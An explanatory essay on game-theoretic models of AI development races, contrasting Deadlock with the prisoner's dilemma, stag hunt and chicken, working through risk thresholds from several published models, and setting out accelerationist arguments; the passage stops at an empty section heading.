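# Deadlock in AI competition: actors who would rather race than see everyone restrained

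## What is a Deadlock game, and how does it differ from the usual models of a race?

In game theory, Deadlock is a game in which each player's best move is to refuse to cooperate, whatever the other does. Both players also prefer mutual refusal to mutual cooperation. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), Deadlock describes companies or governments that would rather see everyone develop the technology at full speed than see everyone hold back.

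Most accounts of an AI race treat it as a prisoner's dilemma rather than a Deadlock. In a prisoner's dilemma, all the competitors would prefer a general slowdown, but each keeps racing because the others might. The two games look the same from outside because everyone races in both. They differ only in whether an actor prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, as it does in Deadlock.

### The prisoner's dilemma and Deadlock

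The simplest model has two actors, A and B, who might be two companies or two countries. Each chooses once, without knowing what the other will choose. To race is to develop or deploy AI as fast as possible. To restrain is to hold back, which could mean pausing, slowing down or keeping humans in charge of decisions. Two actors with two choices each produce four possible outcomes, and an actor's payoffs from them have standard letters:

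- T (temptation) is the payoff from racing while the rival restrains.
- R (reward) is the payoff when both restrain.
- P (punishment) is the payoff when both race.
- S (the sucker's payoff) is what an actor gets by restraining while the rival races.

The names come from the prisoner's dilemma and fit Deadlock badly, because in Deadlock the "punishment" is better than the "reward". It is safer to treat the letters as bare labels. If the actors play the game only once, nothing matters except how each of them ranks the four outcomes, so the tables below use 4 for an actor's best outcome and 1 for its worst, with A's number first in each cell.

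The prisoner's dilemma has the ordering T > R > P > S:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, a choice that gives an actor a better result than any alternative, whatever the others do. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 2. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither actor could gain by changing its own choice alone. If only A switched to restraint, its payoff would fall from 2 to 1.

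Both would do better, getting 3 each, if both restrained. Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient when no other outcome would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Mutual racing is the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient. This is the basis for the common view, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, that the puzzle illustrates a conflict between individual and group rationality.

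Now swap the two middle payoffs, so that P stands above R. The ordering becomes T > P > R > S, and the game is Deadlock:

| Deadlock | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In Deadlock, if B restrains, A gets 2 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 3 by racing. Racing is again dominant for both, and mutual racing is again the only Nash equilibrium. But each actor now gets 3 from mutual racing and would get only 2 from mutual restraint. Mutual racing is efficient, and mutual restraint is the only inefficient outcome of the four.

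Deadlock players differ from prisoner's-dilemma players in preferring a race to mutual restraint (P > R). Both would rather race alone than have everyone hold back (T > R), so a company's wish to be the only one racing doesn't show which kind it is. If both were offered a mutual halt that was certain to be kept, the prisoner's-dilemma player, a conditional racer who races because rivals do, would accept, while the Deadlock player, an unconditional racer, would decline. Without such an offer, their behaviour reveals little about which kind they are, because racing is the dominant choice for each. A record of rapid product releases, or a chief executive's talk of winning, is compatible with either ranking.

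An unconditional racer doesn't have to welcome competition either. T is still above P, so its best outcome is to race while its rival stops. Such an actor can lobby for limits on its competitors without contradicting itself, and its support for restraining others doesn't show whether it would accept the same limits.

Repeating the game, the standard remedy for a prisoner's dilemma, does not sustain mutual restraint in Deadlock. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player may hold back today because cheating would lead to mutual racing later. That prospect does not deter a Deadlock player, which prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. By racing, it gets at least P, the payoff from mutual racing, in every round, which is more than steady mutual restraint would give it.

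The players in Deadlock have no dilemma, because their private interests and their joint interest both favor racing. But the payoffs include only the players' own gains and losses. Suppose the payoffs are sums of money, and that moving from mutual restraint to mutual racing earns A and B a billion dollars each while costing everyone else ten billion. Both players still gain and the game is still Deadlock, but the move is not a Pareto improvement once everyone else is included. Public opinion gives some reason to take the outsiders seriously. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, cites a Pew survey from that February in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

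### Two other neighbours: stag hunt and chicken

The swap that produced Deadlock belongs to a larger pattern. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, works with a map of all the two-player, two-choice games, on which neighbouring games differ by an exchange of adjacent ranks. The prisoner's dilemma has three symmetric neighbours. Exchange its middle payoffs for both players and you have Deadlock. Exchange the top two and you have a stag hunt, with the ordering R > T > P > S:

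| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A does better by restraining too (4 against 3). If B races, A does better by racing (2 against 1). Neither choice is dominant, and the game has two Nash equilibria, one where both restrain and one where both race. Only the first is efficient. The name "Stag Hunt" comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if all of them keep their places, though any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Each hunter wants the stag, so the only obstacle is doubt about whether the others will stay. Katzke and Futerman (2025) classify the race to superintelligence as this kind of game, which they call a trust dilemma, and conclude that states have good reason to cooperate.

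The last exchange, of the bottom two payoffs, produces chicken, with the ordering T > R > S > P:

| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Here A wants to do the opposite of what B does. If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 2 by restraining. The two Nash equilibria are the outcomes in which exactly one actor races. Mutual restraint is efficient but unstable, and mutual racing is the worst result for both, like a head-on collision between two drivers who each expected the other to swerve. An AI race has this structure if both actors think mutual racing is more dangerous than losing.

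In the three games other than Deadlock, R is above P, so both players would be better off under mutual restraint than if both raced, though they may fail to achieve it.

### How models of the AI race leave Deadlock out

The games that modellers usually pick for AI share that feature. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on game-theoretic scenarios, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. In one of its prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister negotiates over autonomous strike drones. Mutual limits would preserve rough parity, accelerating alone would bring a decisive edge in the air, and accelerating together would lead to a costly and dangerous arms race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins an analysis of the United States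 and China with a single-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

Sometimes the exclusion of Deadlock is visible in the algebra. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for people on most or all economic and military tasks. One of the two is certain to get there first. Call the value of arriving first V₁ and of arriving second V₂. If either country accelerates, both bear a catastrophic cost c, which the model takes to be greater than zero. Countries that make the same choice have even odds of winning, so:

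- when both stay at baseline, each expects R = (V₁ + V₂)/2;
- when both accelerate, each expects P = (V₁ + V₂)/2 − c.

The difference between the two payoffs, R − P, is c. Since c is positive by assumption, mutual restraint beats mutual racing in every version of the model. The countries could still be playing either of two familiar games. If x is the chance that a country at baseline wins against one that accelerates, the expected gain from accelerating alone, before the cost, is (0.5 − x)(V₁ − V₂). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain exceeds c and a coordination problem with the stag-hunt ordering if it falls short.

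This is a reasonable way to model two governments that both fear the technology, but it cannot represent an actor who thinks speed does good. For such an actor, c is negative, meaning that acceleration brings a shared benefit, and P is above R. As long as that benefit is smaller than the gain from accelerating alone, the result is the Deadlock ordering. If the benefit is larger, S is also above R, and the actor would rather be overtaken than see everyone hold back. Bruns's map labels that game Compromise, but racing is still dominant and the actor still prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint.

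*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* also rules out Deadlock in its basic model, but for a different reason. The model assumes that losing the race is exactly as bad as winning is good. If both sides race with even odds, each side's expected payoff is therefore zero before accounting for catastrophe, the same as if nobody builds. Any chance of catastrophe then makes a mutual race worse than mutual restraint. A footnote considers the case where losing is less bad than winning is good, and there Deadlock occurs if the risk of catastrophe is low enough.

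Some climate research also leaves out Deadlock. Bruns describes a 2013 study by Stephen DeCanio and Anders Fremstad that identified 25 games as relevant to climate diplomacy. A similar, earlier classification by Perlo-Freeman had 36. The 11 missing games are Deadlock, which Perlo-Freeman called "Warrior", and its combinations with the other rankings. DeCanio and Fremstad excluded them by requiring both sides to prefer mutual abatement of pollution to mutual pollution.

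Deadlock payoffs do appear in AI research, sometimes almost as a by-product. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds. The payoffs within a round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, and the paper identifies this ordering as Deadlock. If nothing ever went wrong, two players who always chose the unsafe option would each earn twice as much per round as two who always chose the safe one. The experiment adds a risk that accumulates over the race, and a high enough risk turns the game as a whole back into a dilemma.

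### When only one actor is in Deadlock

Two competitors need not rank the outcomes alike. Let A keep the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and give B those of Deadlock:

| Mixed game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |

Racing is dominant for A, who gets 4 rather than 3 if B restrains, and 2 rather than 1 if B races. It is also dominant for B, who gets 4 rather than 2 if A restrains, and 3 rather than 1 if A races. Both therefore race, which gives A 2 and B 3. A would prefer mutual restraint, which it ranks at 3, but B ranks that outcome at only 2.

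The two actors rank the four outcomes in exactly opposite order, so the numbers in every cell add up to 5. Any change that helps one actor hurts the other, which makes all four outcomes Pareto efficient. Bruns calls this game Total Conflict. The situation may seem less hostile than that to A, because B races just as a rival would in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. A may spend years drafting agreements on the assumption that B is trapped too. An uneven contest could produce this pair of rankings. According to a footnote in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a side with better odds of reaching superintelligence first can be in Deadlock at low levels of risk even when the other side is not.

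### The advice to think of Deadlock first

Political scientists had met this problem in arms control and trade. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) asked why states sometimes cooperate with no authority above them, and started with their payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, cooperation is desirable but not automatic, which is why those games attracted so much study. Oye distinguished these games from Harmony and Deadlock. In Harmony, no one has any reason to cheat, and everyone gets the shared benefit simply by acting in their own interest. Oye's example is a world of pure economic liberals, who would keep their own markets open whatever other countries did. In Deadlock, there is no shared benefit to gain. Oye wrote that if both Cold War superpowers preferred arms racing to arms control, conflict was inevitable and the word "cooperation" had no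 meaning.

Oye counts a game as Deadlock if at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so the mixed game above qualifies. For example, a believer in national self-sufficiency who prefers mutual protectionism to mutual openness cannot "cooperate" with a free trader, however well the two communicate.

This led to a piece of practical advice that Oye credits to the political scientist Harrison Wagner. Just as medical students learn to think of horses before zebras when they hear hoofbeats, analysts who observe conflict should "think Deadlock" before they ask why the parties failed to realise a common interest, because there may have been none. This is only a starting point, and analysts still need independent evidence about the parties' preferences. A race alone doesn't show that the parties are in Deadlock, since a prisoner's dilemma would have produced the same race.

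That evidence is hard to get. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, judged that the effort to sort international issues into two-by-two games had not developed much, mainly because the theory gave no guidance on how to assign the preferences. Researchers mostly argued about what the right preferences were and what "cooperate" meant in a given setting. Fearon also thought such games were bad models of what leaders face, because there are nearly always many ways to write a treaty, and states must bargain over which version to adopt before they can worry about cheating.

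The objection applies directly to AI, where "restraint" can mean anything from a few months of safety testing to an indefinite halt. A company might prefer mutual racing to a halt, but prefer a shared rule on testing before release to mutual racing. It would then be in Deadlock over the halt, but could be in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with the same rivals over the testing rule.

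## At what level of risk does mutual racing look better than mutual restraint?

An actor ranks the four outcomes based on its beliefs about how good winning would be, how bad losing would be, and how likely the winner's AI is to cause a catastrophe. An actor who thinks the risk of catastrophe is low enough will prefer a race to a general halt. The threshold depends on the actor's other two beliefs, and it is ten times higher in some published models than in others.

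### Deriving the game from beliefs

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* contains a simple model of this kind. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The first to finish wins. What happens next depends on whether the winner's AI is aligned, which means that it pursues the goals its makers intended. The model uses these quantities:

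- If nobody builds, nothing changes and both sides get 0.
- W is the payoff from winning with an aligned AI.
- L is the payoff from losing to a rival whose AI is aligned.
- D is what everyone gets if the winner's AI is misaligned ("doom").
- p is the probability of that misalignment. It is a lower-case letter, and has nothing to do with the payoff P.

If both sides build, each has an even chance of winning. The four payoffs are then:

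- T = (1 − p)W + pD
- R = 0
- P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD
- S = (1 − p)L + pD

The term (W + L)/2 in the formula for P is the average of winning and losing. An actor in a mutual race can expect that average if the AI is aligned, and D if it is not. Mutual racing therefore beats mutual restraint when

(1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD > 0.

In this model, racing is always the better reply to a rival who races. P exceeds S by (1 − p)(W − L)/2, which is positive as long as winning is better than losing. The catastrophe payoff D cancels out because the risk is the same whether one side builds or both do, so its size matters only if both sides might hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model. In that model, the threshold for deploying the technology does not depend on how bad a disaster would be, because one player's waiting does nothing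 to prevent it.

Suppose that W = 10, L = −4 and D = −90, so that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. Three levels of risk produce three different games:

| Risk p | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.00 | 0 | 1.14 | −5.72 | Deadlock |
| 5% | 5.00 | 0 | −1.65 | −8.30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −10.00 | 0 | −15.60 | −21.20 | Stag hunt |

The payoff from mutual racing, P, equals 3(1 − p) − 90p, which reaches zero when p is 3/93, or about 3.2%. Below that level, mutual racing is better than mutual restraint and the game is Deadlock. The payoff from building alone, T, equals 10(1 − p) − 90p, which reaches zero at 10%. Between 3.2% and 10% the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10% it is a stag hunt, in which building alone and winning unopposed is worse than nobody building. Grace (2026) has this possibility in mind when she argues in *AI as a Trojan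 horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view.

### How the stakes move the boundary

Mutual racing is preferable to mutual restraint when the risk of catastrophe, p, is below M/(M + |D|), where M is the average prize (W + L)/2 and |D| is the size of the catastrophic loss. Making the catastrophe eleven times worse (D = −990) lowers this boundary of Deadlock from 3.2% to 0.3%.

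The payoff from losing, L, matters just as much. Under the essay's basic assumption that losing is as bad as winning is good, L would be −10, Deadlock would disappear, and the prisoner's dilemma would cover every level of risk up to 10%. That upper boundary stays the same because the comparison between racing alone and mutual restraint doesn't involve L.

A milder defeat has the opposite effect. If losing costs nothing (L = 0), Deadlock extends to a risk of 5.3%. Defeat could be mild, as a commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argued, because a victorious rival would be unlikely to wipe out the loser and might share many of its values. An actor could even expect to benefit from a rival's success. With L = 4, mutual racing beats mutual restraint up to a risk of 7.2%, and below 4.3% the game becomes Compromise, with both S and P above R.

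This weakens a common argument for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. Such an advantage raises W, but it also makes losing worse, and if the two changes are equal, the average prize stays the same. Katzke and Futerman add that a race is more dangerous under the same assumption, because a rival who expects a decisive defeat has more reason to start a war. People who most fear a rival's victory are therefore less likely to have Deadlock preferences than people who expect the technology to bring great benefits whoever builds it, such as faster cures for disease. If W were 90 in the original example, as large as the catastrophic loss, the Deadlock boundary would rise to about 32%.

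### The front-runner's Deadlock

So far both sides have had even odds. If one side instead has a 70% chance of winning a mutual race, its average prize is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−4) = 5.8, and it prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint at any risk below 6.1%. The laggard's average prize is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−4) = 0.2, so it prefers mutual racing only at risks below 0.2%. Between those two risk levels, the front-runner is in Deadlock and the laggard is in a prisoner's dilemma.

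The two sides differ in this way even though they agree about the danger and about what winning and losing are worth. The front-runner can still have Deadlock preferences when L = −10, the assumption that ruled them out for evenly matched rivals. With a 70% chance of winning, the front-runner's average prize is 4, and it prefers the race at any risk below 4.3%. The laggard's average prize is −4, so it prefers mutual restraint at every level of risk.

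The result depends on whether the halt is permanent, or at least wipes out the lead. A front-runner that expected development to resume later with its lead intact would lose much less by stopping.

### When the danger builds up over time

A single probability p compresses the whole race into one draw. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, spread the danger out. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Meanwhile a safety threshold, which might stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed. As long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Once it goes above, both firms face a hazard, a rate per unit of time at which disaster may strike and end all their profits for good. The main symbols are:

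- g is the speed of the safety threshold, as a fraction of a firm's top speed.
- α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits.
- β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. It is smaller than α, so profits grow when both firms advance together.
- The effective hazard is a constant rate of disaster that would make an endless race worth exactly as much as it is worth under the actual hazard, which may increase as the firms pull further ahead of safety.

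When both firms race, each firm's profits grow at the rate α − β. When both pace, advancing in step with the threshold, they take no risk, but their profits grow only at g(α − β). Pacing therefore lowers their growth rate by (1 − g)(α − β). Joint racing pays more than joint pacing when the effective hazard is below this difference. The two can be compared directly because a constant risk of losing everything reduces the value of future profits in the same way as a higher discount rate.

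In one of Fudenberg and Koh's cases, α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, so the cutoff hazard is ½ × 1 = 0.5. The discount rate r is 3. For each unit of current profit, joint pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.40, and joint racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + hazard). Racing is therefore worth more than pacing at a hazard of 0.3 (1/2.3, or about 0.43) and less at a hazard of 0.9 (1/2.9, or about 0.34).

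Suppose joint racing would make profits grow by 20% a year, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Both firms would then prefer an open-ended race to a safe pace as long as the risk of disaster was below 10% a year. If safety advanced at nine-tenths of top speed, the firms would give up less growth by keeping pace with it, and the cutoff would fall to 2% a year.

There is a second cutoff at (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the worked case. It measures the growth that a firm gives up when it slows down alone while its rival keeps racing. The two cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three ranges:

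| Effective hazard in the worked case | What both firms prefer | What survives in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Joint racing | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Joint pacing | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Joint pacing | Pacing only |

These results concern strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. In the low range, if the firms start level at the threshold, pacing forever is not an equilibrium because either firm could do better by racing whatever the other did, as in Deadlock. In the middle range, both firms would prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too, much as in a stag hunt. In the high range, racing forever is not an equilibrium because the leading firm gains from slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

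The table has no range in which both firms want to pace and yet must race, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma. The firms see each other's progress at once, so a firm that cheats gains little before its rival responds. If progress stays hidden for a time, cheating becomes tempting again. At a constant hazard of 0.9 in the worked case, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows pacing only if the delay is shorter than about 0.6 units of time. In the low range, no delay is short enough and better monitoring would not help, because both firms prefer to race.

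### When a disaster costs only the winnings

A cutoff of 10% a year allows far more risk than the 3.2% for a whole race in the earlier example. Much of the gap comes from the payoff assigned to disaster in each model. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, disaster reduces a firm's profits to zero, while in the earlier example the disaster payoff, D, is −90. If D were 0, mutual racing would beat mutual restraint in that example at any risk below 100%. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took some account of society's losses.

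The same assumption shapes an influential line of evolutionary models. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulate a population of developers who meet in races, and who tend to copy whichever behaviour earns more. A developer can follow safety precautions or skip them. Skipping them multiplies its speed by s, but brings a risk of a setback that wipes out everything it has gained. If the final prize is near and dwarfs the income earned along the way, three zones appear:

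- If the risk is below 1 − 1/s, unsafe development spreads, and the developers are also better off on average than if everyone had been safe. The paper calls this the innovation zone.
- If the risk is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), unsafe development still spreads, but the developers would do better if everyone were safe. This is the dilemma zone.
- If the risk is higher still, safe development both spreads and pays more. This is the compliance zone.

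For developers who move one and a half times as fast without precautions, the boundaries are 33% and 78%. Two unsafe developers reach the prize s times as fast as two safe ones and keep it with probability 1 minus the risk, so they do better if s(1 − risk) is greater than 1. With s = 1.5, this gives the first boundary, a risk of 33%.

The innovation zone is Deadlock. For example, if s = 1.5 and the risk is 20%, an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets T = 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, two unsafe developers get P = 0.6 each, two safe ones get R = 0.5 each, and a safe developer facing an unsafe one gets S = 0. These payoffs are in prizes per unit of time and ignore the small income along the way. With the same s, the dilemma zone begins as a prisoner's dilemma but has the stag-hunt ordering above a risk of 67%. Unsafe development still spreads there because it is the better choice for a developer who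 has no idea what its rival will do.

Han and colleagues find that the 33% boundary does not move when more teams join the race, or when an unsafe developer's disaster also takes its safe rivals' winnings. The dilemma zone does grow with the number of teams. With five teams, it reaches a risk of 94% rather than 78%, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one developer who develops unsafely. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead changes the pattern of competition, so that a few developers compete with many rivals and most compete with only a few. Unsafe development becomes rarer across almost the whole range of risks and speeds. But the payoffs in each contest are unchanged, so the point at which two developers would both rather be unsafe does not change either.

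If the prize is very distant, speed hardly matters, and developers gain from unsafe development by saving the cost of precautions. With the paper's standard figures and no chance of being caught, developers earn more when all of them are unsafe than when all are safe, at any risk below 50%. Safe behaviour may then spread even though the developers would earn more if everyone took risks, which is the reverse of the usual dilemma. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking.

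That conclusion needs care, because "social welfare" in the model is the developers' average payoff, which leaves out the public, and a developer can never lose more than its winnings. The human experiment described earlier, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, uses payoffs from the same family. Over the whole experiment, mutual safety yields a higher payoff than mutual racing once the maximum risk exceeds 13.2%. A high boundary of this kind may describe a start-up with limited liability quite well, but it doesn't show how much risk a government should accept on behalf of its citizens.

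### What is a pause worth?

Every comparison with mutual restraint depends on what happens during the restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and a state that pauses has none. The model rules out Deadlock by assuming that the contest still has a winner when both states pause. "Pausing" therefore amounts to developing with maximum caution, and its only disadvantage is that a state may lose ground to a rival that races.

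In this model, winning safely is worth 1, and the harm from losing control, C, is measured on the same scale. If the states are evenly matched and the loser gets nothing, a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each, and a mutual race is worth 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15C, or 0.275 if C is 1. The pause is better whenever C is zero or more, including when the states are unequal or the loser gets something. The model's assumptions therefore rule out Deadlock, as they do in the model of Abraham and colleagues.

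Roussel and colleagues sort the possibilities into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause. In Trust each pauses if it expects the other to. In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Preemption a mutual race is the only stable outcome, but that alone does not make it Deadlock. According to a footnote, Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma but is not identical to it. The rest consists of uneven contests. Suppose the leader has a 70% chance of winning when both make the same choice, the loser gets nothing, the paper's measure of technological uncertainty is at its low setting of 0.1, and C is 1. By the paper's formulas, the leader would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard races regardless, so the leader races too, even though both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race.

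In Roussel and colleagues' example, the leader is more willing to stop than its rival because a mutual pause lets the leader go on to win safely. In the earlier model, from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the leader is less willing than its rival because it gives up the most when mutual restraint means that nobody ever wins. A front-runner may therefore be sincere both in refusing an indefinite ban and in accepting a slower pace.

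A temporary pause can make the eventual race safer, though waiting may also reduce what the race is worth. Suppose again that W = 10, L = −4 and D = −90, and that an actor puts the risk at 2%. A mutual race now is worth 1.14 to it. If a pause would halve the risk to 1%, a mutual race afterwards would be worth 2.07. The actor should accept the pause unless waiting would reduce that value by at least about 45%. It seemed to prefer racing unconditionally only because the sole alternative considered was never building.

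In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) studies how much a slower pace could improve safety. His illustrative scenario follows three laboratories from the point when AI can automate the engineering behind machine learning to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%, because safety knowledge would have more time to grow. In the scenario, one year of safety work at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. These figures are the scenario's assumptions and results, not forecasts, but they show how a pause could be worth far more than zero.

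Delay does not always help, however. Gan separates the danger of training a more capable model from the danger of having existing models in use. A pause stops the first but not the second. If all the danger came from use, at a rate that did not rise with capability, slower development would only prolong the exposure. Someone who believed this, or who thought delay would cause deaths by postponing useful technology, would give a pause a negative value. If a pause is worth −3 in the running example, the Deadlock boundary rises from 3.2% to 6.5%.

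The value of stopping also changes as the technology advances. An earlier model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that only developing AI is dangerous and that a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. Stopping is therefore worth more to a firm with a profitable product than to one with nothing to sell. The paper shows that firms will not stop before a monopolist would. Until then, further development raises a monopolist's profits by a larger percentage than the rate of disaster it adds. The same firm could thus reject a halt early on and want one later, without changing its values.

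### A single winner

In every version above, the *Prisoner's Dilemma* essay's model assumes that the race ends with the first superintelligence and that this system, if aligned, prevents any later one from doing harm. The author noted in a comment that the results change if the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe.

If each side's AI independently carries the risk p and the other numbers in the running example stay the same, there are two chances of disaster when both sides build, instead of one. This makes mutual racing less attractive and lowers the Deadlock boundary by half, to 1.6%. Between 1.6% and 7.5%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 7.5% and 10%, it is chicken, because adding a second dangerous system is worse than conceding the race. Above 10%, each side does best to hold back whatever the other does.

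A world of many competing AI systems is therefore less favourable to Deadlock than a race with one winner, unless the systems keep one another in check. Someone who expects such checks could argue that a mutual race is safer than a single project. The risk would then be lower under P than under T, which none of these models allows.

### Whose estimate of the risk?

In the models, p is also the same for every actor, although actual estimates of the risk differ widely. Roussel and colleagues list differing beliefs as an extension for later work. In the running example, an actor who puts the risk at 1% is in Deadlock, a rival who puts it at 5% is in a prisoner's dilemma, and one who puts it at 15% is in a stag hunt. The true risk affects their choices only through their beliefs about it.

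An actor may also trust its own AI more than a rival's. Suppose A thinks its own system has a 1% chance of being misaligned and B's has a 20% chance. Building alone is worth 9 to A, and letting B build alone is worth −21.2. A mutual race with even odds is worth the average of the two, −6.1. A is therefore in a severe prisoner's dilemma. It would be in Deadlock only if it thought the risk from B's system was below about 5.8%.

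An unconditional racer in this model must therefore be fairly relaxed about its rivals' AI as well as its own. Confidence in its own safety work is not enough to make an actor prefer a mutual race. A laboratory that calls itself the only responsible developer has a strong reason to want everyone stopped if it cannot stop only its rivals.

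## Why do some techno-optimists want faster AI whatever their rivals do?

Accelerationism is the view that faster AI development is good, either in itself or for its results. Accelerationists would object to a worldwide halt even if every company and government were certain to comply, because they think the delay itself does harm. This makes them the clearest example of unconditional racers, although some of their reasons are compatible with a pause.

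### The accelerationists' own case

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in May 2022. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it. He is the physicist Guillaume Verdon. That July, Verdon and a co-author known as bayeslord explained their thinking in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They credit the philosopher Nick Land with the founding text of accelerationism and share his view that capitalism is a form of intelligence.

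Verdon and bayeslord claim that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy. In their view, life spreads because living things are good at this, and intelligence helps them find new sources of energy. Companies, states and markets continue the process on a larger scale. The two conclude that people should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

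They also draw on the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. They expect central control to slow a civilisation's adaptation because it reduces variety. By this reasoning, a halt that everyone joined would be worse than a halt by one company, because nobody would be left to experiment.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, a16z, invests in AI companies, reached a similar conclusion through a more familiar argument. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay a16z published in June 2023, he argues that human intelligence has improved almost everything people care about and that AI can multiply it. He calls developing and spreading AI a moral obligation. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which he published that October, is more combative. In it he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost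 lives" and likens the resulting deaths to murder. He also endorses accelerationism by name and lists Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

The firm still promotes both essays. In January 2026 it reissued two recordings from 2023, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* and *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*. In its summary of the conversation with Casado, one of its partners, the firm presents fears of existential catastrophe as misplaced.

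### The premise that makes a halt harmful

Without the physics, the main argument runs as follows:

1. AI will save lives and raise living standards, and most of the gains will go to people other than its developers.
2. Delay forfeits some of these gains for good, because people who die in the meantime cannot benefit later.
3. The risk of catastrophe is small, or building more capable AI is the best way to reduce it.
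4. A halt therefore does harm, even if everyone joins it.

The claim about delay explains why these techno-optimists rank P (everyone races) above R (everyone holds back). In an ordinary race, an actor that stops falls behind rivals that carry on, but that disadvantage disappears if they stop too. Deaths that AI could have prevented would continue even if every rival stopped, so mutual restraint would still do harm. The claim about risk must also hold, because a large enough danger would outweigh any harm from delay.

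The claim that the gains spread widely implies that losing the race matters less. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value. Someone who cared mainly about the other 98% would lose little if a competitor got there first, and might prefer being overtaken to a general halt, which is the ordering of the Compromise game.

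Andreessen makes an exception for China, whose dominance he describes in *Why AI Will Save the World* as the greatest risk of AI. His preferences towards China look like ordinary Deadlock. Fear of China alone would make him only a conditional racer, because an agreement that China was certain to keep would remove that fear. His claims about lives and living standards would still be reasons to race under such an agreement.

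### Jones: extinction risk in exchange for growth

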